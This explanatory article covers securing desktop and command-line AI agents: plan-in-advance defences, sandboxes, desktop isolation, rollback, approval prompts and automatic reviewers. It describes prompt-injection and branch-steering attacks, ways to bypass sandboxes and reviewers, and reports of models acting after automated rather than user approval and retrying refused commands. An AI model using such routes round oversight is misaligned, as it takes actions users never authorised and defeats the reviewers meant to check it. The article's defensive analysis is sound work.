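The perception model carries out `look` and `find`. For `check`, another model compares the description with the expected condition and returns only true or false. An ordinary program then picks the matching branch.

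If a notification contains an instruction to send the payroll file, the agent won't send it, because the plan has no step that opens or sends that file. An attacker can't use the notification to add such a step, since the planner never reads it. Unlike training or a classifier, this design guarantees that repeated attempts will also fail. The planner's provider never receives the screen either, so a firm could use a large commercial model for planning and run the perception model on its own computers.

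This protection causes many tasks to fail. On OSWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 tasks within 15 steps without it. With a plan fixed in advance, the model solved 31 of those, or 28%. The total rose to 62, or 57%, when the team counted a task as solved if any of five separate plans worked. The paper's abstract reports the 57% figure, but achieving it in practice would require knowing which plan to use, since a bookkeeper can't try five plans for a bank payment and keep the best result.

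An agent that planned ahead used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. A variant called Fides goes back to the planner at every step while still hiding the screen's contents from it. It solved about as many tasks but used 29.6 times as many tokens.

Desktop plans are long because the planner has to prepare for windows it can't see. In AgentDojo, a test in which agents use well-defined tools such as one for sending email, an average plan has about five tool calls and four branches. The desktop plans averaged 41 calls and 40 branches, and roughly half of each plan was fallbacks that never ran. Preparing for different screens still helped. When the planner wasn't told to look and check before acting, the system solved 11 of 60 tasks in up to three tries, compared with 35 for the full method.

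Fixing the agent's steps in advance doesn't stop an attacker from putting deceptive content on the screen. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Many browser plans include a step that closes a cookie notice, so the researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The perception model located the fake notice, the agent clicked it as planned, and the click opened the attacker's site.

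They tried two remedies. The first compared the screenshot with the page's underlying structure. It caught a simple fake banner, which the page labelled as an advertisement, but failed when the banner supplied its own misleading structure. The second asked another model to confirm the target. This used 6.57 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, and the model couldn't block fake notices without also blocking a lot of legitimate work. An advertisement with specially altered pixels got past both checks.

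Commands are easier to protect from hidden instructions than clicks are, because a command usually specifies what it will do. A harness can restrict `send_email` to addresses inside the company, whatever the model has read. The equivalent action on a screen is `click(700, 450)`, which might send an email or close a window, and a rule about coordinates can't distinguish the two. Skills are nearly as easy to check as the email tool, while free-form shell commands are harder to check than skills but easier than clicks.

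Some tasks don't suit a fixed plan in either design. In the OSWorld 2.0 expense task, for example, the steps depend on the company's written instructions. The planner has to read those instructions before it can write the steps, so anyone who can edit them can determine part of the plan.

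## Isolation, permissions and undoing changes

An agent will eventually follow an instruction planted by an attacker or make a serious mistake of its own. Isolating the agent limits the damage even if nobody notices the attack or mistake. The isolation has to suit the agent's design, because a command and a click run with the permissions of different programs.

### Why a shell sandbox doesn't contain a click

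When the bookkeeper's agent runs its renaming script, the shell and the programs it starts rename each file through calls to the operating system. A sandbox attaches rules to those processes, and the operating system blocks any call that breaks the rules. If the rules allow changes only in the invoices folder, a mistake in the script can't damage the payroll folder next to it.

When the agent clicks, the harness only sends an input event. If the click lands on "Export" in an accounting program, the program writes the file itself.

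```
command:  agent → sandboxed shell → file       (the sandbox's rules apply)
click:    agent → accounting program → file    (the accounting program's rights apply)
```

A sandbox around the agent's process can block the agent's clicks entirely, but it can't limit what another program does in response to a click it lets through. An agent whose commands can access only invoices could still read the payroll sheet by opening it in the bookkeeper's copy of Excel, because Excel runs with the bookkeeper's rights. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because it uses its own rights on behalf of another program that lacks them.

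Commands can escape the sandbox the same way if it lets them contact programs running outside it. On many Linux desktops, a command that can connect to the display can send clicks with `xdotool`, so the sandbox has to block that connection too.

OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge this difference. OpenAI applies Codex's sandbox to file access and shell commands, and controls screen use through a separate list of approved applications. Anthropic warns in *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, a help page for its office-work agent, that there is "no sandbox between Claude and your applications". In its safety advice for Cowork, Anthropic adds that Claude clicks and types "without the permission checks that gate other Cowork tools".

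### File and network limits for commands

By default, Codex on a user's own computer can change files in its workspace (the folder it is working in) but has no network access, which the user can turn on in a settings file. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex asks for approval before it edits a file outside the workspace or runs a command that needs the network. Codex also has a read-only mode for planning. In the cloud version, users can allow access to the whole internet or only to a list of domains.

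Claude Code has a sandbox for its shell tool that limits access to files and the network, according to *Claude Code Can Now Control Your Mac*, a guide from the software vendor Apidog. GitHub's *About cloud and local sandboxes* describes a similar local sandbox for Copilot CLI, still in preview, which also restricts system capabilities. Users who don't want commands to run on their own machine can choose a cloud sandbox instead.

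The renaming job fits within these limits because it needs only one folder and no network access. If a file name contained a planted instruction to upload the payroll file and the agent followed it, the upload command would fail or trigger a request for approval.

However, a rule against editing files outside the workspace may not stop a command from reading them, and the model receives whatever the command prints. If the same model also controls a browser, it could type the payroll figures into a web page even if its commands have no network access. A firm that gives one agent both tools has to consider what they can do together.

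### Four ways to enclose a desktop

To contain clicks, a developer has to enclose the whole desktop or restrict which applications the agent can operate. The main options, from strongest to weakest, are:

| Enclosure | What it protects | What the agent can still reach |
|---|---|---|
| Disposable virtual machine | The real computer's files and windows | Anything copied or shared into the machine; accounts logged in there |
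| Container with a virtual display | Much the same, with a thinner wall | Any folders the developer connects; accounts logged in there |
| Separate user account | The user's open windows and most private files | Shared folders and programs; accounts logged in under the agent's account |
| The user's own desktop, with approval for each application | Applications the user hasn't approved, with some gaps | Everything the approved applications can open, including accounts already logged in |

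Each step down the table makes the user's real files and programs easier to use, which is why people choose the weaker options.

### Virtual machines and containers

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. An agent that damages it leaves the real computer unharmed, unless the agent finds a flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine. The user can delete the virtual machine after the job or restore a clean copy. Anthropic recommends using a dedicated virtual machine or container with minimal privileges, and advises developers to keep login details away from the model.

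For the bookkeeper, someone would have to install the accounting program in the virtual machine and copy in the invoices and the database. If they share the whole Documents folder to save time, the agent can reach the real payroll files again, and deleting the virtual machine afterwards won't undo any changes the agent made to them.

The machine can also be in a data centre. Microsoft offers a cloud environment called Windows 365 for Agents and promises that developers can move an agent between it and a local computer without rewriting the agent's logic. In November, Microsoft's *Windows 365 at Ignite 2026* (2026) promoted such cloud PCs for both people and agents. As with any remote desktop, a customer's data has to move to the provider.

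If all the agent's work is on websites, an isolated browser may be enough. OpenAI advises developers to turn off browser extensions and local file access where they can, and to start the browser with no environment variables. Environment variables are settings that a program inherits from whatever starts it, and they often include access keys.

A container separates a group of programs from the rest of the system but shares the real computer's kernel, the core of its operating system. It starts faster and uses less memory than a virtual machine, but a flaw in the kernel could let the agent escape the container. Anthropic's reference desktop runs in a container, and OpenAI publishes instructions for building one with a virtual display and Firefox. In the command that starts OpenAI's container, the `--rm` setting deletes the container when it stops, and the `-p 5900:5900` setting opens a port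 so that a person can watch the desktop and take over. By default, Docker, the program that runs the container, also accepts connections to that port from other computers. A developer who runs the command without a firewall or a good password could let anyone on the office network control the agent's desktop.

### A separate account on the same computer

Windows can give an agent its own user account and desktop. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes a standard account, without administrator rights, and a workspace that limits how much of the user's desktop the agent can see. The agent can work in one session while the user works in another. Microsoft has promised to defend the workspace's boundaries as it does other security boundaries in Windows.

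Applications the agent opens, such as the accounting program, run inside the agent's session with the rights of the agent's account. This mostly removes the confused deputy problem, because Excel in that session can open only what the agent's account can open.

Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a preview version in which an agent can get read and write access to six of the user's folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Newer preview builds ask for consent first, and the user can choose "Allow Always", "Ask every time" or "Never allow" for each agent. But the choice covers all six folders together, so a bookkeeper who keeps invoices and payroll files in Documents can't use this setting to share one without the other.

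The agent's account can also use any program installed for all users and any folder open to every account on the computer. An administrator can restrict this access by installing programs only for particular users.

Browsers store logins in a part of the user's profile outside those six folders, so an agent in its own account should start logged out of the user's bank. This is a large advantage over working in the user's own session, but it ends once somebody logs in to the bank inside the workspace so the agent can finish a job.

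A separate account also makes the records clearer, because Windows can log the agent's file deletions under a different name from the bookkeeper's.

### Microsoft's containers for agents

In June, Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), in which developers list what an agent may use and Windows enforces the list. MXC is meant to let agents work without the full authority of the user's session. InfoQ's *Windows Platform Security and the Race to Secure AI Agents* (2026) describes MXC's isolation options, from isolating one process or session to using micro virtual machines and Linux containers, which were still being planned at the time.

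MXC became generally available in October. *Microsoft Execution Containers*, the October announcement, gives the example of an agent that has to update a website. The agent may change the website's files and read the production server's configuration, but it may not edit that configuration, even if doing so looks like the fastest way to finish. The agent can't change the policy, so neither the model nor code it has written can grant more access. This is stronger than an instruction in the prompt, which planted text might override.

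Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* that companies would "soon" be able to manage these containers through Intune, Microsoft's tool for controlling company devices. Until then, a small firm depends mostly on its agents' developers to use MXC and write sensible policies.

An agent that works through the screen needs session isolation or a virtual machine, while containers suit an agent that runs commands. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes an agent that runs in the user's session and whose tool calls and code can run in containers. If that agent also clicks on programs in the user's session, neither a container nor a shell sandbox around its code restricts those programs, because they run outside it.

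### The user's own desktop

Many people will want the agent on the desktop they already use, where their software is installed and their accounts are logged in. The operating system does less to restrict the agent there. On a Mac, the Screen Recording and Accessibility permissions given to the agent's program don't limit which other applications it can see or operate. The product has to enforce that limit itself, by asking the user to approve each application and blocking actions in any that aren't approved.

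Copilot, Codex and Claude ask before they use an application. In Copilot and Codex, the user can choose to always allow an application and cancel that choice later. In Claude Code, an approval lasts for the current session, or for 30 minutes if the session came from Dispatch, a feature for sending Claude tasks from a phone.

Anthropic's *Desktop application* also sets a fixed level of control for each type of application:

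| Level | What Claude can do | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| View only | See the window in screenshots | Browsers, trading platforms |
| Click only | Click and scroll, without typing or shortcuts | Terminals, code editors |
| Full control | Click, type, drag and use shortcuts | Everything else |

The view-only rule for browsers steers Claude towards separate browser tools, which have their own checks. The click-only rule prevents Claude from typing a command into a terminal window, but Claude could still run a script outside the shell tool's sandbox. It could use the shell tool to write the script in the project folder, then click the code editor's Run button to start it with the editor's rights. The user would first have to approve the editor, and Anthropic labels that request "Equivalent to shell access". Finder, the Mac's file manager, gets the warning "Can read or write any file".

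OpenAI doesn't let Codex operate terminal applications or itself through the screen, because it could use them to bypass its security policies. Codex also can't log in as an administrator or approve the Mac's security prompts. If it could approve those prompts, it could click "Allow" on a request for its own permissions.

Restricting applications works less well than restricting files, because applications open one another. If Claude clicks a link in an approved email program, the link can open in Chrome even if the user never approved Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the link from opening. Opening a link can sometimes be enough to leak data to an attacker, because the address can contain the data and opening it sends that data to the attacker's site.

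Anthropic advises against approving banking, healthcare or government applications. Its help page lists investment and cryptocurrency applications as blocked by default, while its Claude Code documentation puts trading platforms in the view-only group. A user who wants to be sure should add such applications to the block list and keep them closed.

Claude Code on the Mac hides other applications while it works, so that their contents, such as an open email, stay out of its screenshots. It also leaves its own terminal window out of the screenshots.

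Codex can work while nobody is at the desk. If the user turns on locked use, Codex temporarily unlocks the Mac for a task sent from another device. It covers every display and locks the Mac again if it detects somebody using the keyboard or pointer. These precautions protect the computer from passers-by, but they don't limit what the agent can do, and they make it less likely that anyone is watching it.

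An organisation can disable desktop control in Copilot, but *Securing Claude Cowork*, a guide by the security vendor Harmonic Security, found no equivalent switch for Claude's computer use in September. Anthropic offers computer use only on personal plans, so a firm may have no control over an employee who uses it on an office computer through a personal subscription.

### Accounts that are already logged in

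None of these enclosures protects an online account that is logged in inside it. The bank keeps its records on its own servers and accepts a payment from a disposable virtual machine just as it would from the bookkeeper's laptop. OpenAI tells Codex users that a site may treat the agent's clicks and submitted forms as the account owner's.

A virtual machine protects the computer, but if a firm keeps its books online, the computer is the least valuable part of the set-up. The agent can ruin the books as easily from inside the virtual machine as from outside it.

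The simplest remedy is to keep the agent logged out of everything it doesn't need. Claude's desktop app has a built-in browser without the user's saved logins or history. A separate Chrome extension uses the logins in the user's own browser. The built-in browser is enough to look up a supplier's address, but to download a bank statement, the agent needs the bookkeeper's login or one of its own.

An allow list also helps by naming the websites the agent may reach and blocking the rest. OpenAI recommends listing permitted actions as well as domains, and Anthropic recommends a list of domains to reduce exposure to malicious content. If the accounting job needs only one website, the list can contain only that site, and a planted instruction to send data to any other site will fail.

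A list of domains can't separate safe from unsafe actions on the same site, though. Reading a balance and making a payment usually happen on the same bank website, so the list permits both or neither. If the list includes the firm's email service, an attacker can ask the agent to email the payroll file without leaving the permitted sites. The list of actions would have to handle that, but in a direct loop the harness may receive only a click at certain coordinates.

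The bank or accounting service can block payments while allowing the agent to view statements, and it can do this better than the harness can. If the service lets the firm create a second login with view-only access, the agent can use that one. Every payment attempt will then fail, whether it comes from a click, a script or a terminal agent.

### Copying a live desktop

Isolation limits what an agent can damage, and giving the agent a copy to work on lets the user discard any damage. This is fairly easy when the agent changes only files. If a project uses Git, a program that tracks versions of files, Claude's desktop app gives each session its own copy of the project, and changes stay there until someone commits them. Changes made by clicking in applications are harder to isolate and undo. In Codex, they may not appear in the review pane until the application has saved them to a file that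 the project tracks. A half-completed form or a changed setting may never appear there.

TClone, which Huang and colleagues published in May, copies a whole running Linux desktop, including open windows, unsaved text and the clipboard. Before a task, it saves a version of the desktop and creates a copy for the agent, while the user keeps working in the original. The agent can make further copies to try different approaches, return to an earlier version after a bad step, or delete a copy that failed. At the end, the user or a set policy determines which changes to bring into the original desktop.

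Copying everything in memory and on disk each time would take too long, so TClone relies on copy-on-write, in which two desktops share the same data until one changes it:

1. TClone briefly freezes the desktop and records its running programs, without copying the contents of memory.
2. It rebuilds the same programs in a new container and points them at the original's memory, marked as read-only.
3. When either desktop writes to a shared piece of memory, the system makes a private copy of that piece for the one that wrote.
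4. A background process saves the recorded version to disk while both desktops continue to run.

Files work in a similar way. Each copy has its own display, pointer and clipboard, so the agent doesn't move the bookkeeper's mouse.

Huang and colleagues compared TClone with KVM, which copies whole virtual machines, and CRIU, which saves and restores running Linux programs. TClone made copies up to 4.9 times as fast as KVM and 3.4 times as fast as CRIU. Whole tasks ran up to 1.9 times as fast as with KVM and 1.5 times as fast as with CRIU. With 16 copies running at once on an ordinary desktop computer, copying took about 10 seconds with TClone and over 50 with CRIU.

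These are comparisons with other ways of copying the desktop, so they don't mean that TClone makes an ordinary agent faster. If f is the share of time that the KVM version spent on copying, the two best figures imply roughly

```
(1 − f) + f / 4.9 = 1 / 1.9
f ≈ 0.60
```

Copying took about 60% of the KVM version's time and, by the same calculation, nearly a quarter of TClone's shorter run. An agent that makes no copies would avoid this delay. The delay is reasonable if it lets a user undo the deletion of a folder, but a bookkeeper who needs one figure from a report may not want to wait.

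The tests measured speed and memory, but not whether agents finished more tasks by trying several approaches or how much harm the copies prevented. TClone also needs a modified Linux kernel, so it won't help with an accounting program that runs only on Windows.

### Limiting what a copy can use

TClone can also give each copy fewer rights than the original. The earlier measurement on OSWorld tasks showed that most of the access on a machine goes unused, so TClone has many rights it can remove.

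Huang and colleagues record which calls, files and devices an application uses while a person operates it. That record becomes an allow list for the agent's copy of the application, and standard Linux security features enforce it. For example, a browser session rarely needs an SSH key, so the agent's copy can run without access to one. The agent does not help write the list, which prevents a hijacked agent from giving itself broad permissions.

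This suits a direct loop better than command-line control, because an agent that clicks through the same menus as a person will probably need the same files. But an agent that writes a Python script needs programs that the person never opened, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, so the list would block useful work unless somebody widened it. Installing software and changing system settings require separate rules because the access they need is so irregular.

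### What a rollback can't undo

Restoring a desktop doesn't recall an email or cancel a payment, and TClone doesn't try to do either. It can even make the records less accurate, because the computer returns to an earlier state and the rest of the world doesn't:

Suppose a snapshot is taken at 10:00, when invoice 118 is unpaid and the bank balance is £9,000. At 10:04, the agent pays £1,200 for the invoice and marks it as paid. At 10:06, it deletes the wrong folder, and at 10:07 the user restores the 10:00 snapshot.

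       On the computer: the folder is back, and invoice 118 is unpaid.
       At the bank:     the balance is £7,800.
```

The bookkeeper, or the agent on its next attempt, might now pay the invoice again. To prevent this, the harness should keep its log of outside actions somewhere the rollback doesn't affect, and the agent should check the bank before it retries.

The same problem affects anything stored online. If the agent edits a spreadsheet in Excel for the web, the changes are saved on Microsoft's servers, and restoring the local desktop does not undo them. The spreadsheet's own version history may be able to reverse them. No rollback can retract private data that has reached the model provider or an attacker.

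Trying several approaches at once makes this worse. If three copies of the desktop each try a different way of paying invoice 118, and two succeed, the supplier gets paid twice, even though the user keeps only one copy. TClone closes all outside connections when it makes a copy, because a remote server can't sensibly treat two desktops as one client. Each copy must then reconnect, and Huang and colleagues propose using that moment to restrict the network, delay outside actions until the user has chosen a copy, or require approval.

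An email at the end of a job can wait in a queue until the bookkeeper accepts the result, but an action can't be delayed this way if the agent needs a response from outside to continue. For example, a tax website might issue a reference number only after the agent has submitted the form, and the agent can't fill in the rest of its records without that number.

Timing also limits rollback on the computer itself. Until the user accepts the agent's changes, discarding them doesn't affect the user's own work, which is on a separate desktop. After that, the agent's changes are mixed with the user's. If the bookkeeper discovers on Thursday that the agent corrupted the accounts on Monday, restoring Monday's version also removes three days of correct entries, which someone has to retype.

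## Asking the user and checking actions automatically

Restoring the bookkeeper's desktop won't reverse a £1,200 payment, so the user or a second model has to check the payment before the agent makes it. Checking an action requires working out what it will do, which is much easier from some requests than from others.

### What a reviewer needs to see

The effect of a short command is usually clear from its text, but a long script can hide what it does. It might assemble a file name from several variables, or download and run a second script, in which case the dangerous part isn't in the first script at all. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic reviewer instructed to judge what a command would really do. If the agent writes code to a file and then runs the file, the reviewer assesses the code. It treats a chain of commands as one action.

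To judge a request such as "click at (1400, 900)", a reviewer needs the screenshot the model was using, with the position marked on it, and preferably the control's name from the accessibility tree. A description such as "the Export button in the November report window" is enough for most people. The screenshot also has to be recent, because a dialog may have opened over the button since it was taken.

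Key presses are just as hard to judge. Enter starts a new line in a text editor but sends the message in many chat programs, so a harness that asks the user only before clicks on "Send" will miss messages sent with Enter.

When a task is delegated, the outer program may have only one approval for dozens of steps. The bookkeeper approves "put the November figures in the spreadsheet", and the terminal agent runs 40 commands that the bookkeeper never sees. Anthropic's system reviews the second agent's actions as they happen and adds checks before and after the job. Before the handover, it compares the task with what the user asked for, because the second agent receives the task as if the user had written it, which makes everything in it look authorised. When the work comes back, the reviewer reads the whole record of actions in case planted text took control of the agent partway through. This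 final check can only attach a warning, because the commands have already run.

### A poor question and a better one

Suppose the agent is about to pay invoice 118. It could ask the bookkeeper in either of these ways:

```
Poor:    The agent wants to click at (1400, 900). Allow?

Better:  Pay £1,200 to Harlow Paper for invoice 118?
         From:  the firm's current account
         To:    account ending 4471 (last payment: account ending 2093)
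         Risk:  the bank may not be able to recover the money
         [Pay]   [Don't pay]   [Show the screen]
```

The poor message is accurate, but it gives the bookkeeper no basis for a decision except trust in the agent. The better one follows OpenAI's advice to explain the action, how the agent will carry it out, and the risk. If the action shares private data, the message should also state which data, who will receive it and why. The most useful line in the example is probably the changed account number, because the change could come from a forged invoice.

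If the agent pays with a command such as `pay --invoice 118 --amount 1200`, the harness can copy the details from the command into the question it shows the user. In a direct loop, the model usually has to read the details off the screen and write the question itself. If it misreads the amount, the question will show the wrong amount, and a hijacked model could misstate it deliberately. Showing the payment page next to the question lets the bookkeeper compare the two.

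### When the agent should ask

OpenAI sorts risky actions by how much the user has to be involved:

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| The user takes over | The last step of changing a password; getting past a browser's security warning or a paywall |
| The agent always asks just before acting | Making a payment; deleting data; sending a message; changing who can open a file; running newly downloaded software |
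| Prior approval is enough | Logging in to a site the user asked to visit; uploading, moving or renaming files; accepting a website's "are you sure?" warning |

A bookkeeper who asks the agent to rename 200 invoices has already permitted the renaming, so the agent can proceed without asking again. The agent must still ask before sending any money, even if the bookkeeper has told it to "pay this week's invoices". Only the user's own instructions count as permission. If the bookkeeper pastes in a supplier's email with the line "please update our bank details", the email doesn't authorise the update.

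OpenAI's rule on timing is that the agent should do as much safe work as possible and stop to ask just before the risky step. By then it can name the payment's amount and recipient. If it asked "May I make payments today?" instead, the bookkeeper would have to approve payments that nobody has worked out yet. The agent can ask once about five payments that are ready to go, but it shouldn't include later steps that are still unclear.

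The drawback is that the job may stop while the bookkeeper is at lunch. In Codex, GPT-6 Astra can ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, according to OpenAI. It still waits for a reply before making consequential decisions.

An agent needs to ask the user before it types private data into a web form, because typing the data already counts as sending it. A web page's code can read each character as it arrives and pass it to the server, as search boxes do when they suggest the rest of a phrase. If the agent types an employee's bank details into a fake payroll page and then asks whether to submit them, it has asked too late. Opening a web address that contains private data also counts as sending it. On a command line, the data in a script can't reach a website until the script runs, so the agent can ask just before running it.

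### Whether the agent does ask

These rules normally reach the model as written instructions, called a confirmation policy. They work only if the model recognises a risky step when it gets there. OpenAI ran its workplace tests both with and without such a policy:

| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, without | GPT-5.6 Sol, with | GPT-6 Astra, without | GPT-6 Astra, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
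| Leaked data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Overall | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy cut Sol's unauthorized transactions by about 80% but its leaks by less than 40%. Payments are fairly easy to recognise because the page usually has a button labelled "Buy" or "Pay". An agent may attach the wrong file without recognising it as a leak, so it doesn't ask the user first. The policy made little difference to Astra, which already made few of these mistakes.

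An agent can also ask for permission and then act without waiting for the user's answer. In simulated hacking exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra often asked the user for permission (81%) but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of those cases, its reasoning showed that it knew the messages were automated. A harness can prevent this by holding the action until the user presses a button that the agent can't operate, which is easier to do when the action is a `pay` command than when it is a click.

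### Approval fatigue

People who see a long series of harmless requests tend to stop reading them, which is called approval fatigue. The best figures on it come from coding. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do seem to read requests that merit their attention.

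Most of the requests are harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic tested this more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replacing the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the command only 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% when it appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

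The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a bookkeeper handling the firm's bank account. That could explain a low overall rate, but it less easily explains why the rate fell during a session, since the stakes were just as low at the start.

Some users turn off the prompts altogether. In June, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks off. Many users had also written rules that allow every command beginning with `python`, which is close to allowing everything, because a Python program can delete files or send them anywhere. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had the same rule.

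A sandbox is a safer way to reduce approval prompts. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval, while the other 720 would each have interrupted somebody.

Clicks don't benefit from this, because a shell sandbox doesn't contain them. If a harness asked about every click, the user would have to answer 50 times during a 50-click job, which helps explain why desktop products usually ask once per application.

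### Letting a second model decide

In automatic review, a second model or classifier judges a proposed action before it runs. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, part of the Codex documentation, describes an agent that decides in the user's place whether a command that needs to leave the sandbox may run. Claude Code's version is called auto mode. Both are meant to block actions such as leaking private data, searching for passwords, weakening security and causing damage that is hard to reverse.

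| | Codex Auto-review | Claude Code auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Requests to go beyond the sandbox, including network access and new websites | Most shell commands, web requests, delegated tasks and file changes outside the project |
| What the reviewer receives | The user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their results | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls |
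| What it doesn't receive | The agent's hidden reasoning | Anything the agent wrote to explain itself; tool results |
| When it stops trying | After 3 refusals in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews | After 3 refusals in a row, or 20 in a session |

Codex and Claude Code would treat the bookkeeper's renaming script differently. In Codex, the script stays inside the workspace, so the reviewer never receives it, even if it adds the wrong year to every file. Claude Code would normally send the script to its reviewer, but the reviewer would have no way to check whether the year was right. In Codex, the user, not the reviewer, still decides which desktop applications the agent may use.

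Anthropic doesn't show its reviewer the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. It also leaves out tool results, because they can contain text planted by an attacker. But then if the agent cancels "job abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the ID came from a search or the agent made it up. OpenAI's reviewer could check, since it receives tool results and can look things up, but it is also exposed to whatever an attacker put in those results. When Anthropic tried giving its reviewer the extra material, the reviewer did worse at catching overreach.

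When the reviewer refuses a request, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer method. In the OpenAI sample, the reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests and refused seven. The agent found another way to continue after four refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The user was therefore interrupted three times instead of 720. Trębacz and colleagues estimate that, in general, interruptions fall roughly 200-fold.

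### How often the reviewer is wrong

A reviewer can block harmless actions or allow harmful ones, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. As Anthropic first described it, auto mode made a quick yes-or-no judgement, then reasoned at more length about anything it had flagged.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real cases of overreach missed | Invented data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
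| Quick judgement alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| With the longer check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The longer check removed about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubled the misses. The 17% represents about nine actions out of only 52. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to clean up a proposed set of code changes doesn't clearly give permission to overwrite the project's history. In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer for its dots agents was also somewhat weaker when the user's authorisation was ambiguous.

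Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of invented cases of overreach. It caught 99.3% of prompt-injection cases that involved running an attacker's code or sending data out, but that figure fell to 90.2% when deletions and data tampering were included. They think it fell mostly because the reviewer judged the extra cases too minor to block. They also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and warn that it can't protect against a model that deliberately hides its purpose.

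Harmless actions are so common that even a low false alarm rate produces most of the blocks. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 actions overreach, and apply the rates for the full version of auto mode:

```
harmful and blocked:     10 × 0.83      ≈  8
harmful and missed:      10 × 0.17      ≈  2
harmless and blocked:    9,990 × 0.004  ≈ 40
```

Five out of six blocks would then be mistakes. That is tolerable if the agent tries another way, but it would be a nuisance if the job stopped at every block and the bookkeeper had to return to the desk.

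The reviewer still looks good next to a tired person. Anthropic gave auto mode the same 1,053 dangerous commands that its testers had seen, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers blocked 143. Only six of those were commands that auto mode had allowed, so having a person check as well would have raised the total to

```
(937 + 6) / 1,053 ≈ 89.6%
```

Anthropic sells the product and designed the comparison, and the testers had nothing of their own at risk. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In an earlier article, it conceded that switching to auto mode is arguably a change for the worse for someone who reads every request carefully.

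### The effect on computer-use tasks

Most of those figures concern commands. For screen work, the clearest evidence is OpenAI's internal computer-use benchmark, whose tasks are chosen to bring out bad behaviour. With automatic review, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unintended outcomes fell from 22.0% to 4.3%, and GPT-6 Astra's fell from 2.4% to 1.8%. The relative reductions are

```
GPT-5.6 Sol:    (22.0 − 4.3) / 22.0  ≈  80%
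GPT-6 Astra:    (2.4 − 1.8) / 2.4    =  25%
```

Review prevented 177 unintended outcomes per 1,000 tasks with Sol and six with Astra. Astra without review also had fewer unintended outcomes than Sol with review, so on this test, using a more careful model helped more than adding a reviewer. The mistakes Astra still makes probably look reasonable in context, and they may be just as hard for a second model to spot.

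The two starting rates come from a set-up with no confirmation step. OpenAI notes that Codex users never encounter this set-up, so review would add less to the product than these reductions suggest.

Review also depends on the agent accepting a refusal. OpenAI tested this by starting agents just after the reviewer had refused a request. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, usually by sending a similar command again. Astra never tried, even though OpenAI had deliberately made some of the reviewers easy to evade.

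Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test attacks in which planted instructions tried to make agents steal data or commit fraud. Automatic review cut the attacks' success rate against Sol in Codex from 19.03% to 5.83%. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Claude models without it, so there was almost nothing for auto mode to prevent. Codex's reviewer has since changed, and the test did not include the safeguards built into both companies' browser tools.

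### A reviewer with a stated error limit

A developer can test how often these reviewers fail, but the result doesn't guarantee anything about the next action. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) adds a guarantee through conformal risk control, a statistical method that uses past cases to keep the average error below a chosen limit. The system checks the taps, swipes and typing of phone agents.

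A model gives each proposed action a risk score s between 0 and 1. If s is no higher than a threshold τ, the system carries out the action. Otherwise another model chooses between asking the user, making the agent reconsider and stopping. To set τ, the developer needs n past actions with labels, where ℓ is 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one. The loss L counts only harm that gets past the threshold:

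```
L_i(τ) = ℓ_i   if s_i ≤ τ
L_i(τ) = 0     otherwise
```

For a chosen limit α, the system uses the highest τ that satisfies

```
( L_1(τ) + L_2(τ) + … + L_n(τ) + 1 ) / (n + 1)  ≤  α
```

The extra 1 allows for the worst case, in which the next action is harmful and gets through. With 999 past actions and a limit of 1%, the threshold can let through at most nine harmful ones. The chance that the next action is both harmful and carried out is then at most 1%, on average.

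That limit applies to each proposed action, not to a whole task. At 1% per action, a 50-step task could contain 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 harmful actions on average, or one for every two tasks. A firm would want a far lower limit for payments, but that needs more data. For a limit of 0.01%, the formula requires at least 9,999 past cases, even if no harmful action gets through in any of them.

The guarantee also requires exchangeability, which means that the new action must be like a random draw from the same pool as the past ones. A redesigned app can break this assumption, and so can an attacker who builds a screen to get a low risk score. Feng and colleagues suggest giving more weight to past cases from the apps now in use, which should help when apps change but offers little protection against an attacker.

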